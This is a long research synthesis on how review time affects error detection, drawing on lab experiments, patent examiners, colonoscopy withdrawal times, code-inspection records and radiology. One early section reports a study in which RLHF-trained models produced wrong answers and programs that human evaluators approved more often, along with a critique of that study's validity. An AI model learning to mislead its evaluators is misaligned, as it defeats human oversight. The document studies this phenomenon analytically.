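None of the 62 comparisons involved reading code or text. Rarity also had a larger effect when participants learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because repeated confirmation that nothing was there taught them to expect nothing. Code reviewers seldom get feedback that quickly, so rarity may affect them less than the laboratory results suggest. Even so, a catch rate measured with frequent planted faults could be well above the rate for the rare flaws in ordinary reviews.

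### Judging AI output against the clock

The experiments so far treat the flaw as incidental, but a system trained to win approval may produce errors that are hard to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small language models, far weaker than current ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce output that people, or a program imitating their judgements, will rate highly.

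In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, given the model's argument for one of them. In the other, ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. No participant knew whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers trained two versions of the model for the passage questions, one with a reward model built for that task and one with a reward model based on general user preferences.

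| Task | Time limit | Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific reward | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general reward | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' accuracy barely improved, but evaluators approved many more of their mistakes. For programs, the chance of catching a wrong one fell from 70% to 52%. The students evaluating them spent slightly longer on the programs produced after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort doesn't explain the drop. The wrong programs produced after training were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Anyone measuring review depth by minutes spent and tests run would have concluded that it had increased slightly, even though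 detection got worse.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. To read one in full in the three minutes allowed, an evaluator would have had to read more than 1,200 words a minute, several times most people's reading speed. The evaluators must have looked for relevant parts and relied on the model's argument for the rest. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits, so their results can't show how many more errors people would have caught with ten minutes per passage or an hour per program.

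Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection to the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that training cut the passages so short that in about 86–88% of examples the model could not have worked out the right answer. The reward program was never given the passage. Under those conditions a model can only learn to sound convincing. When they fixed these problems and repeated the general-reward training with a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of stagnating.

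Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings this way and did not repeat the human evaluation. Their criticism badly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. It matters less for review time, because the evaluators did catch fewer errors in one model's work than in another's in the same amount of time. A relationship between review time and error detection measured on one author's work may therefore not hold for another's, or for the same AI system after an update.

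More recent experiments vary the time available, but they measure outcomes other than errors caught. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people either ten or thirty minutes to reach a decision from a set of conflicting documents and defend it in an essay. Some had a chatbot from the start, while others had it only for the last third of the session or not at all. People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays when they had ten minutes, but those who started without it did better when they had thirty.

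The extra twenty minutes greatly helped people who began without the chatbot but did little for those who had it from the start. Writing an essay differs from reviewing one, but if reviewers behave similarly, extra time will help them less when they start from an AI-written summary of the change than when they first form their own view.

Time pressure may also make people rely more on the AI. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as evidence that people under time pressure rely more on external tools. It uses this finding to validate a new measure of reliance, by checking that the measure is higher for people given one hour to finish a coding task than for people given four.

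However, people who take longer to decide can still rely on wrong AI advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more to lose took longer to decide, yet tended to defer more often to wrong advice from an AI. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased people's reliance on AI predictions mainly when the predictions were wrong. Participants who saw the most persuasive explanations also took the longest to answer. In both experiments, people chose how long to take, so the extra time may not have caused the errors. They may have been slow because they were unsure, and a confident argument may then have persuaded them.

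### From a short task to a working day

These experiments probably overstate how well reviewers detect flaws at work, for several reasons. Flaws were common in most of the experiments. Only 106 of the 372 people who opened the file-position experiment finished it and passed a minimal check that they had taken the review seriously, whereas a company's coverage figure also counts reviews by people who did not take them seriously. Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a correct and fully confident verdict on a program and $1 for a confident wrong one, and few reviewers at work have such a direct incentive to get each item right.

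Other features of these experiments tend to make reviewers catch fewer defects than they would at work. Fregnan and colleagues wrote a change that belonged to no existing project, so that no participant would have an advantage. A colleague who has worked on the same code for years would know which parts are fragile, and could ask the author about anything odd. An experiment's catch rate is therefore a poor estimate of the catch rate in any particular workplace. The direction of an effect, such as more misses at double speed, is more likely to carry over, because the task was unrealistic in the same ways at both speeds.

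The short duration of these experiments is harder to allow for. In one earlier experiment, nearly all the radiologists managed to report in half their usual time, but they said they could not have continued under such pressure. Sokolovskaya's radiologists read only twelve scans each at the faster speed. Over months at that speed, they might learn which parts of a scan they could safely skim, or they might tire and miss more than they did in the experiment.

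## When the time allowed changes: patent examination and colonoscopy

Work records can track reviewers for years, whereas laboratory experiments last hours. But in those records, the time spent usually depends on the item and the person, which makes the effect of time hard to isolate. Changes in the time an employer allows partly solve this problem. If a new rule or pay grade changes how long a reviewer has for each item while the items stay much the same, any change in what the reviewer finds is more likely to be due to the change in time.

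### Patent examiners

The US Patent Office changes how much time it allows examiners for an application. An examiner searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, and compares them with what the applicant claims to have invented. The law presumes that the application is sound, so an examiner who can't state a reason for refusing it has to grant the patent. As in most code review, an examiner who finds no flaw approves the work, even if they missed one.

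The patent office sets quotas that imply a number of hours per application, and each promotion cuts those hours by 10 to 15%. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) reports that an examiner's hours fall from 45.1 at pay grade GS-7 to 23.4 at GS-14 for inventions in artificial intelligence, and from 19.7 to 10.2 for compound tools, a much simpler field.

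Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications that the patent office closed between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner's work across grades, which removes lasting differences in strictness between examiners. Supervisors assign applications within small technical units without first judging their merit, so a newly promoted examiner should receive much the same mix as before.

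Examiners granted more patents after every promotion. Their grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7, or 10.3 points higher in an analysis that controlled for years of experience. The overall rate was 68%, and Frakes and Wasserman estimate that it would be about 14 points lower if all examiners had as much time as those at GS-7.

The earlier formula gives the approval rate as 1 − qp, where q is the share of flawed submissions and p is the detection probability. Since q should be roughly constant here, a higher grant rate suggests a lower p. On the larger estimate, an examiner goes from refusing about 46% of applications to about 27%. If examiners never refuse a sound application, this implies that their detection probability falls by two-fifths, while the smaller estimate implies a fall of roughly a quarter. Under the random-search formula, halving the time can never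 cut detection by more than half, and the cut approaches half only when time was already short. A fall of two-fifths would mean that even the examiners with the most hours could have found much more with extra time.

The grounds for rejection changed too. Examiners can reject an invention as not new if a single earlier document describes it. To reject it as obvious, they usually have to combine several documents, which takes longer. Between GS-7 and GS-14, obviousness fell by 5 percentage points as a share of the grounds for rejection, from an average of about 45%, while rejections on other grounds only levelled off. This matches the theoretical prediction for flaws that span two places. Examiners also seem to have searched less. Their share of the prior art listed on granted patents fell by 5 percentage points, though by only 2 after allowing for experience.

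Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners and found that the grant rate jumped at each promotion and eventually fell again as the examiner stayed in the grade. By the ninth year at GS-14, it was more than 5 percentage points below its level on arrival. The evidence for the lower grades is thinner because it comes from the minority of examiners who stayed in them for years. Experience therefore seems to make examiners stricter in the long run. *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (Lemley and Sampat, 2012) had found that more experienced examiners granted more patents. That correlation made experience seem to cause leniency because more experienced examiners also had fewer hours per application.

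#### Were the extra patents worse?

Some of the additional grants could have been correct. To check, Frakes and Wasserman looked at 172,103 US patents whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which have similar standards and spend more on each application. Both foreign offices accepted 44% of these inventions on average. The share was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted by examiners at GS-14 than for those granted by examiners at GS-7.

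This difference understates how weak the extra patents were, because it averages them with patents the examiner would have granted anyway. Suppose an examiner goes from granting 54 applications in 100 to granting 73, and the share of granted patents that both foreign offices also accept drops from 49% to 42%. These figures, which are close to the estimates, imply that both offices would accept only about 4 of the 19 extra patents. However, failure abroad doesn't always mean that a patent is invalid, because applicants sometimes abandon a foreign application for commercial reasons.

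In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020), Frakes and Wasserman compared drug patents on active ingredients with "secondary" patents on features such as dosage or the use of a capsule. Examiners can search for a chemical structure fairly easily, but judging whether a new dosage is obvious takes more work. After an examiner's promotion, the share of newly granted secondary patents that the European office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points, with no such fall for patents on active ingredients.

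#### Other explanations

Promotion can change an examiner's supervision as well as the hours allowed. At the top grades, examiners gain the right to sign off their own decisions, so they might grant more because nobody is checking. Grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in supervision, but supervisors may relax informally. A 2010 reform helps separate the effect of time from that of supervision, because it gave every examiner two more hours per application, whatever their grade, without requiring any change in supervision. Frakes and Wasserman found that their indicators of validity for secondary drug patents then improved.

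Another objection is that applications do not reach examiners at random. Righi and Simcoe (2019), in *Patent examiner specialization*, showed that examiners specialise even within narrow fields, and that specialists grant fewer patents. This would bias a comparison of the same examiners before and after promotion only if promotion changed the applications they received. Frakes and Wasserman found little sign of such a change in two features that examiners can't influence, the size of the applicant and whether it had filed abroad first. In the drug study, they also got nearly identical results from units that appear to assign applications by serial number.

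Growing skill is harder to rule out as part of the explanation. Senior examiners more often allow an application at the first decision, which looks like rubber-stamping. Wilson-deGrazia (2019), in a chapter of *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics* written with two co-authors, argues that examiners learn to agree on amendments with applicants that make the application acceptable at once. This accounts for most of the rise in first-decision approvals without a loss of quality, though he still found a difference in quality between junior examiners and those at GS-14. An examiner who finds a flaw and has it fixed before approving the application has not missed it, so the calculation above probably overstates the fall in detection. But better amendments would not explain why more of the resulting patents fail abroad.

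All these results concern allotted hours rather than time spent reviewing. Examiners can spread their hours across their caseload, and nobody recorded how long they spent on each application. The findings therefore show what happens when an employer tightens or loosens a quota, not that an examiner who spends longer on one application will judge it better. Limits on slides per day in cytology laboratories also work as quotas.

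Frakes and Wasserman roughly calculate that giving all examiners the hours allotted at grade GS-7 would save more in lawsuits than it added in salaries. More hours may still not be worth their cost. A post on the law blog Written Description (2014) points out that the best number of bad patents isn't zero, because many patents never matter to anyone.

### Three measures of a colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the colon to the caecum, at its far end, and inspects the lining mainly while pulling the camera back. Medical researchers have studied the depth of this inspection unusually closely, and doctors judge it by three figures.

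The *caecal intubation rate* is the share of examinations in which the camera reaches the far end of the colon. It measures completion, much as nominal coverage does, and a doctor can score 100% while looking at very little on the way out. *Withdrawal time* is how many minutes the doctor takes to bring the camera back out, usually counted only when the doctor removes nothing, because removing a growth adds time. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

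In the earlier notation, the adenoma detection rate is qp, where q is the share of patients with an adenoma and p is the chance that the doctor finds at least one in such a patient. We can't calculate the catch rate, p, from this because nobody knows q. But if two doctors see similar patients and one has twice the detection rate of the other, the doctor with the lower rate finds no adenomas in at least half of the patients who have them.

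*Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy* (Barclay et al., 2006) reported larger differences than that within one practice, where 12 experienced doctors carried out 2,053 first-time screening examinations. The doctors' adenoma detection rates ranged from 9.4% to 32.7%, and their average withdrawal times when no polyps were removed ranged from 3.1 to 16.8 minutes. Doctors who averaged at least six minutes found abnormal growths in 28.3% of patients, compared with 11.8% for faster doctors.

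A doctor's average time doesn't depend much on how difficult any one patient is, but slower doctors may differ in other ways. MDedge, a medical news site, describes a comparison of two doctors, one of whom was known to miss more adenomas. That doctor took 6 minutes 41 seconds on average, and the other took 8 minutes 55 seconds. Experts who watched recordings also rated the slower doctor's technique higher, so the extra two minutes may have come from looking properly behind folds and cleaning the lining.

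Larger records have the same weakness. *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*, an analysis of 31,780 colonoscopies, reports that detection rises steadily with withdrawal time, with no threshold. Predicted detection is 13.6% at six minutes, 21.0% at eight and 28.2% at ten. The paper's headline estimate is that each extra minute multiplies the odds of detection by 1.14. Starting from 13.6% at six minutes, that would give only about 17% at eight, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Some of the rise could also be reverse causation, since a doctor who finds something may slow down to look at it.

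### Nine minutes against six

A randomised trial removes most of these doubts. Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate*, assigned 1,027 patients to a six-minute or nine-minute withdrawal, with a timer to help doctors keep pace. Doctors found adenomas in 27.1% of the six-minute group and 36.6% of the nine-minute group. A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 4 to 15 percentage points.

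The extra minutes helped most where inspection was likely to be weakest. The rate rose from 23.5% to 36.8% among less experienced doctors, and from 11.9% to 21.4% in the proximal colon, the part farthest from where the camera enters. Doctors knew how long they had to spend, so some may have tried harder in the longer examinations.

In a later trial, Zhao's group had doctors examine 733 people twice, once for nine minutes and once for six, in random order. According to HealthDay (2023), doctors missed a smaller share of adenomas when the nine-minute examination came first. Examining people twice comes closer to measuring the probability of detection directly, because the second examination finds some of the adenomas the first one missed.

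US standards have moved towards longer examinations, but they rely chiefly on what doctors find. The American College of Gastroenterology and the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ASGE) revised their quality indicators in 2024. According to Healio's *New ACG, ASGE quality indicators for colonoscopy include 3 key updates* (2024), the minimum adenoma detection rate is now 35% among patients aged 45 and over. ASGE gives a minimum average withdrawal time of eight minutes in normal examinations, up from six. It also advises that doctors who reliably reach the caecum need only occasional checks of their completion rate. That rate no longer distinguishes good doctors from poor ones once nearly everyone completes the examination. Rex's *ASGE/ACG Quality Task Force Updates Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy* (2024) puts the adenoma detection rate first among the indicators that all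 doctors should measure. Before the final text appeared, a speaker on ReachMD had said that withdrawal time would probably not be one of these priority indicators.

### A minimum time as a rule

Sawhney and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time*, give good reason not to rely on time alone. They studied a hospital that asked all 42 of its endoscopists to spend at least seven minutes on withdrawal. Across 23,910 colonoscopies, the share of eligible examinations that met the minimum rose from 65% to almost 100%, but the number of polyps found per examination, initially 0.48, did not significantly increase. The result was the same for polyps of every size and for both screening and surveillance examinations.

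This conflicts with the trial less than it appears to. About two-thirds of the examinations already met the rule, so it could lengthen only the rest. If those became two minutes longer, the average examination grew by 0.7 minutes. In Zhao's first trial, three extra minutes raised the number of polyps per patient by about a fifth, from 0.9 to 1.1. At that rate, 0.7 minutes would raise it by about 5%. A gain that small would be hard to detect, and because the hospital had no comparison group, other changes over the same period could have hidden it.

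But the doctors may also have used the added minutes badly. Detection depends on how long a doctor spends looking, but the recorded withdrawal time also includes waiting. Without a target, doctors have little reason to wait, so a long withdrawal usually means a lot of looking. Under a seven-minute rule, a doctor who would have finished in five can comply either by looking for two more minutes or by leaving the camera in place. In Zhao's trial, the timer governed the speed of withdrawal, so doctors had to spread the extra minutes along the colon.

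A third possibility is that the fast doctors had poor technique and would recognise little more even if they took more time. The trial gives some evidence against this, because its less experienced doctors gained the most, but the habitually fast doctors may not be the inexperienced ones. Sawhney's results can't separate these explanations, because all three predict high compliance with little change in detection.

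The design of the target could affect which of them applies. According to NEJM Clinician, the practice that Barclay studied went on to adopt an eight-minute target, with two minutes for each segment of the colon. A doctor can still wait out the two minutes in each segment, but can no longer rush through most of the colon and make up the time at the end. In Hsieh, Tseng and Chou's *Targeting Withdrawal Time to 6 Minutes can Increase Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (2009), one endoscopist found more polyps when aiming for six minutes. That was a single doctor who wanted to find more, which is a very different case from 42 doctors being told to comply.

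Withdrawal time can be a good sign of care until a hospital makes it compulsory. Before the hospital's rule, a manager could learn something about a doctor who usually took seven minutes. Afterwards almost every doctor took that long, so the manager could learn very little from the figure. Any measure of review depth can lose its value in the same way once managers reward it.

The adenoma detection rate is harder to inflate by waiting, since the doctor has to find an adenoma. But finding a second or third adenoma in the same patient doesn't raise it. The rate also works only because q is fairly stable, since a doctor's patients this year have about as many adenomas as last year's. A software team that counted the share of changes in which reviewers found a bug couldn't rely on q being stable. If its developers switched to a better AI model, the share could fall by half even though the reviewers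 read as carefully as before.

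## Code inspection records: lines per hour, size of change and defects found

Software teams have recorded how fast they review code and how many defects they find since at least the 1970s. Most of the limits in today's review guides, such as 200 lines an hour, go back to such records. In nearly all of them, reviewers chose their own pace, and the number of defects in the code varied by an unknown amount between reviews.

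### Fagan's inspections

In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM set out a formal way to review software in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. The usual team has four members: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, who runs the inspection, and the program's designer, its coder and a tester. Each of them first studies the material alone, mainly to understand it. The team then meets, and a reader, usually the coder, paraphrases the material until the team has covered every piece of logic. This prevents anyone from skipping a file, though people can still stop listening. When someone interrupts to point out an error, the moderator writes it down and the team moves on without trying to solve it. Afterwards the author makes the repairs and the moderator checks them. If the repairs changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

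Fagan gave rates for code of 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. He called them conservative and meant them for a first schedule, which a project could revise as it built up its own history. The rates apply to a whole team, so they involve much more work than the same rates would for a single reviewer. Four people who prepare and meet at these rates spend about 59 hours on a thousand lines, while one person reading at 200 lines an hour spends five. Fagan advised teams to meet for no more than two hours at a time, because they tended to find fewer errors after that until they had switched to a different activity for a while.

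He measured inspections by the percentage of the product's existing errors that they found, though in practice the total includes only errors that somebody eventually found. In one case from systems programming, design and code inspections together found about two-thirds of the errors reported during development. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of a business program found 82%. Yet the Aetna team covered 709 lines an hour when preparing for its code inspection and 539 an hour in the meeting, roughly four to six times the rates for systems programming.

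This suggests that a sensible speed for an operating system can be needlessly slow for other software. It doesn't show that reading faster helps, because the business program was probably easier to understand. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1977) told each site to adapt the time estimates to its own circumstances. Bell Laboratories' *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) similarly derived recommended rates from several hundred code inspections and later test results.

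### The Cisco study and the 400-line limit

The familiar limits on review size come from a study at Cisco Systems that SmartBear, which sells code review software, completed in 2006. SmartBear summarised it in CM Crossroads' *Largest Case Study Code Reviews Ever*. Over ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change to Cisco's MeetingPlace conferencing software before it entered the code base. They worked on screen, without meetings, and SmartBear's own product logged the lines, hours and defects. The study covered 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code.

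SmartBear concluded that a review should ideally cover no more than 200 lines, and never more than 400. It also concluded that reviewers should read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour and stop after 60 to 90 minutes. The reviews it studied averaged 1,280 lines, more than three times its maximum, though a few very large changes may account for much of that average.

The main evidence for the size limit is a chart in which the number of defects found per thousand lines drops steeply once a review exceeds 200 lines. According to SmartBear, the data "shows exactly where the boundary is" between an acceptable amount of code and too much. But the chart can't separate how well people reviewed from how many defects there were to find:

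defects found per line = defects present per line × detection probability

Small pieces of code may contain more defects per line. McCann, in *When Is It Cost Effective to Use Formal Software Inspections?* (2004), plotted how often programmers had revised each class, a self-contained unit of code, in two Java projects. Revisions per line were roughly inversely proportional to the square root of class size. If defects in code changes followed the same pattern, a 400-line change would have half as many per line as a 100-line change. Reviewers who were equally good at both would then look half as effective on the larger one when measured by defects found per line.

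Dividing defects by the number of lines can also produce a steep drop by itself. Suppose every review finds exactly one defect. The density is then 10 per thousand lines for a 100-line review and 2.5 for a 400-line review, and a chart of density against size falls fastest at the small end. The speed chart has a similar problem. SmartBear says to expect about 15 defects per hour of reviewing. At a constant 15 an hour, reviewers would find 75 defects per thousand lines when reading 200 lines an hour, 30 at 500 and 15 at 1,000. If the code is similar throughout, faster reviewers do miss more defects, but the curve is smooth, with no boundary at 400 or 500 lines an hour.

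SmartBear's one-hour limit on reviews does not follow from its limits on size and speed. SmartBear reasons that if nobody should review more than 400 lines at once, or faster than 400 lines an hour, then nobody should review for more than an hour. But a cap on speed sets a minimum time, so a reviewer who reads 400 lines at 200 lines an hour obeys both limits and takes two hours. SmartBear also cites a general finding that concentration fades after 60 to 90 minutes, which is a better reason for the limit but does not come from the Cisco data.

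SmartBear did recognise the problem with defect density in one case. In about 15% of reviews, the author had added explanatory notes, and reviewers found hardly any defects. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had made reviewers less careful. SmartBear read 300 of these reviews and concluded that the authors had caught their mistakes, because reviewers were arguing with the notes and looking at other parts of the code. It therefore took low defect density to mean fewer defects in annotated changes but missed defects in large ones, and its summary describes no similar check for the large changes.

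SmartBear also had a commercial interest in the result. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that the study examined lightweight review "using our tool", and the summary concludes that lightweight reviews are effective and efficient. Mike Conley discussed the full chapter in his blog post *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* and wrote that it seemed a bit like a sales pitch. He also reports that SmartBear did not fully trust the logged defects and took its defect statistics from the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. It counted as a defect any code change that would not have happened without the review, which would include a better variable name.

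### Developers reviewing their own programs

Kemerer and Paulk (2009) used a better measure and better controls in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*. Their data came from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers write a series of programs and record their time and defects at each step. They analysed two data sets, of 371 and 246 programs. They measured reviews by defect removal effectiveness, the share of the defects present that a review removes, so a reviewer could score well even on a program with few defects.

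Kemerer and Paulk used ordinary regression and mixed models, which allow for the fact that several programs come from the same person. Without that allowance, if careful developers both read slowly and find more defects, the analysis could attribute the effect of their skill to their reading speed. Review rate still had a significant effect after they accounted for developers' ability and other features of the process. Reviews at the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less found nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code.

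This is probably the best evidence from software that slower review finds a larger share of defects. It gives much less support to 200 lines per hour as a threshold. Kemerer and Paulk took that figure from existing advice, and review rate would also be significant in their regression if detection fell steadily with speed. The rate is not safe either, since developers who kept to it still missed more than a third of design defects and perhaps nearly half of code defects. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which also used course data, found that design reviews caught 53% of the defects introduced during design. That is a little below Kemerer and Paulk's figure for reviews at the recommended rate, which could be because some of the developers read faster or because the two groups differed in other ways.

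The developers were all reviewing programs they had written themselves for a course. Developers already know what their own code is for, so they need little time to get oriented, but they may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the defect. It is hard to say which effect matters more, so these catch rates are a poor guide to what a colleague would find. Adjusting for ability also doesn't rule out reverse causation, which is a concern with the colonoscopy records too.

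Paulk's dissertation, *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (2005), used the same kind of course data as well as project records. Paulk found that teams might hold their reviews consistently and still read faster than the recommended rate, which is nominal coverage without the recommended depth. He also found that years of experience had no significant effect on software quality, so a study that used experience as a proxy for ability would have controlled for very little.

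### A straight line or a curve

McCann, an engineer at Lockheed Martin, proposed a specific relationship between speed and detection:

E = 1 − 0.00075R

R is the preparation rate in lines of code per hour of labour, and E is the share of all eventually discovered defects that the inspection finds. E falls by 7.5 percentage points for each additional 100 lines an hour, and the straight line relating E to R reaches zero at about 1,330 lines an hour.

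The exponential curve from search theory can also be written in terms of R, because the time spent on each line is 1/R. If reviewers recognise every defect they look at, the curve is E = 1 − e^(−k/R). The table uses k = 460 lines an hour, which makes the two formulas agree at a catch rate of about 50%.

| Lines per hour | McCann's straight line | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 99% |
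| 200 | 85% | 90% |
| 400 | 70% | 68% |
| 700 | 48% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 37% |
| 1,300 | 3% | 30% |

Between 100 and 700 lines an hour, the straight line and the curve never differ by more than seven percentage points, and inspection records are far too noisy to tell them apart. They differ more at high speeds, where the straight line predicts that a reviewer finds nothing and the curve predicts that they still find almost a third of the defects.

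McCann's zero is therefore not evidence of a threshold. He says that a non-linear model would be more appropriate near either end of the line. Readers also cannot check the fit, because his real data belonged to a confidential project and he published simulated data with the same characteristics instead. E excludes defects that nobody discovers, so the true catch rates would be lower.

The model is more useful for showing where a recommended speed can come from. McCann chose the rate that minimises the combined cost of inspection and testing:

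R* = √(D / (T × I × 0.00075))

He sets D, which converts preparation time into total reviewing time, at 4; T, the labour saved by catching a defect before testing, at 16 hours; and I, the number of defects per line, at 0.04. The best speed is then 91 lines an hour, at which inspectors catch 93% of the defects. In his example, a team reading 600 lines that slows from 300 lines an hour to 91 would spend 18 more hours on the inspection and save 60 in testing and repair. If the code had a tenth as many defects, the best speed would rise to 289. This agrees with the earlier theory of optimum inspection speeds.

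### NASA's check of its page rates

*An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops, 1990) described 203 inspections at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs uncrewed space missions. The more pages a team inspected, the fewer defects it found per page. The laboratory limited meetings to two hours and advised moderators to cover at most 40 pages in each, so teams with more pages usually had to go faster.

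Only 34 of these inspections covered source code. The rest covered requirements, designs and tests. Inspectors found many more defects per page in requirements documents than in code. If teams inspected fewer pages of requirements at a time, the type of document could explain some of the pattern.

In *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, Shull and Seaman (2008) tested whether NASA's guidelines, based on data from the early 1990s, still held. They collected records of 2,529 inspections from 81 projects, though many of the records were incomplete. The table gives the average number of defects found, with the number of inspections in brackets.

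| Guideline | Period | Guideline followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended pages per hour | To 1994 | 15.6 (115) | 7.4 (355) |
| Recommended pages per hour | From 1995 | 4.4 (23) | 4.1 (134) |
| Meeting under two hours | To 1994 | 8.5 (460) | 22.7 (29) |
| Meeting under two hours | From 1995 | 3.7 (184) | 27.6 (7) |

In the older inspections, teams that kept to the recommended page rate found about twice as many defects. In the newer ones, the difference almost disappeared and was not statistically significant. A year earlier, the same project had reported that the page rate still mattered in the newer inspections. The researchers then found that some NASA centres had entered the whole team's hours as the length of the meeting, and correcting this removed the effect. Only 23 of the newer inspections followed the guideline, so the researchers could easily have missed a real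 effect. Most inspections fell outside the recommended range, including 76% of the older ones and 85% of the newer ones.

Teams found far more defects in meetings of more than two hours, the opposite of what the guideline would suggest. These meetings may have run long because the team had more material to cover or more defects to discuss, so this is weak evidence against a limit on meeting length. When Shull and Seaman combined the two periods, teams that followed the page-rate guideline found more defects per page but fewer per hour of work, as one would expect if extra time brings diminishing returns.

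Shull and Seaman then looked for thresholds by plotting page rate, meeting length and team size against several outcomes, but saw no obvious natural cut-offs. The plots were messy enough to hide one, but none of the other records shows a threshold either. SmartBear inferred its boundary from a ratio that would fall as reviews got larger even if people read equally well, and Kemerer and Paulk used a limit that others had already recommended. A gradual decline fits the records at least as well as a threshold does, and an organisation that adopts 200 lines an hour is choosing a convenient point on that decline.

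### The dissent from Lucent

In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (1997), Porter, Siy and colleagues questioned whether the rules of an inspection matter much. They worked with a team at Lucent Technologies that was writing a compiler for telephone switching software. Over 18 months and 88 inspections, they randomly chose whether one, two or four people would review each piece of code, and whether to use one team or two. When there were two teams, they also randomised whether the author fixed the defects the first team found before the second team began.

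Two reviewers found as many defects per line as four, and a single reviewer found fewer. Splitting four people into two teams made no difference. Reviewers on the same team seldom found the same defects, which suggests that each missed many and that four people should have found more than two. The larger teams dismissed more of the issues that individuals had raised, so Porter and colleagues suspected that these teams had rejected some real defects during the meeting.

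The experiment did not vary reading speed, and teams generally kept to Lucent's limit of 300 lines over at most two hours, so it can't show the effect of faster reading. The number of defects also depends heavily on the definition used. Of the issues recorded at meetings, only 18% were true defects, while 60% led to changes in readability or style and 22% led to no change. The Cisco study's definition would have counted the first two groups, 78% of the issues, as defects.

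The results varied widely whatever the team size, and *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (1997), by the same group, examined why. The group's model explained about half of the variation in the number of defects found. Code size, the code's function within the compiler and the presence of two particular reviewers accounted for about 46% of the variation, while team size, number of teams and repairs accounted for about 2%. The code's function was correlated with who wrote it and when, so the model can't separate those influences. The group concluded that better techniques for finding defects would help more than further changes to the structure of inspections.

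These percentages mix the two factors in the equation above. Larger or harder code has more defects, so reviewers find more even if their detection probability stays the same. Only the two reviewers' share, about 18% of the variation, clearly reflects detection. That is still far more than the process settings explain, but the researchers picked these two reviewers from eleven because they fitted the data, which inflates their share.

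Reviewers' preparation time correlated only weakly with the defects they found (0.26). Porter and colleagues left it out of the model because finding defects itself takes time. The follow-up compares the effects of code, people and team structure but does not measure the effect of speed, so it does not contradict Kemerer and Paulk.

### Coverage and participation in modern review

Few teams now hold inspections like Fagan's. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* found that open-source reviewers look at small changes in their own time and within their own areas of expertise, a practice it calls "drastically different from traditional inspection". A review rate that suited four people in a meeting room may be wrong for a specialist reading a 30-line change at a desk. The specialist may know the surrounding code well, or may need to open several other files to understand the change.

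In their study of Qt and other projects, McIntosh and colleagues measured participation separately from coverage, using the shares of changes that were self-approved, hastily reviewed or not discussed. They estimated from their models that low coverage was associated with up to two additional defects per component after release, and low participation with up to five.

The figures of two and five are the largest effects in the models, and they come from observational data. A component whose changes get no discussion may also have fewer people who test or understand it, so getting reviewers to comment more would not necessarily remove the extra defects.

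## Reading time and workload in radiology and cytology records

Hospital computers log when a radiologist opens a scan and when they sign the report, and many radiology departments keep a file of errors that colleagues found later. Researchers can combine the two to compare the time spent on misread scans with the time spent on correctly read ones. Researchers at two hospitals checked these records, and neither group found that most errors came from quick readings, even though the radiologists in Sokolovskaya's experiment missed more when they worked at double speed.

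### Why slow readings can contain more errors

Vladimir Ivanovic and colleagues studied scans of the brain, spine and neck at a large academic hospital. They compared 564 examinations that had a diagnostic error with 1,019 that did not, matching them by radiologist and type of examination. Those with errors had taken slightly longer to interpret, an average of 16.3 minutes against 14.8. The difference became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how many examinations the radiologist had read that shift, whether it was a weekend, and other circumstances. Radiology Business reported that errors were also associated with busier shifts and weekend work.

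Radiologists spend less time on each scan during busy shifts. Among shifts with the same number of scans, the ones that took longest were probably the hardest. The measure of time was also crude, because it started when the previous report was completed. If a phone call interrupts a radiologist halfway through a scan, the log records a long interpretation time, and the interruption itself may cause a miss.

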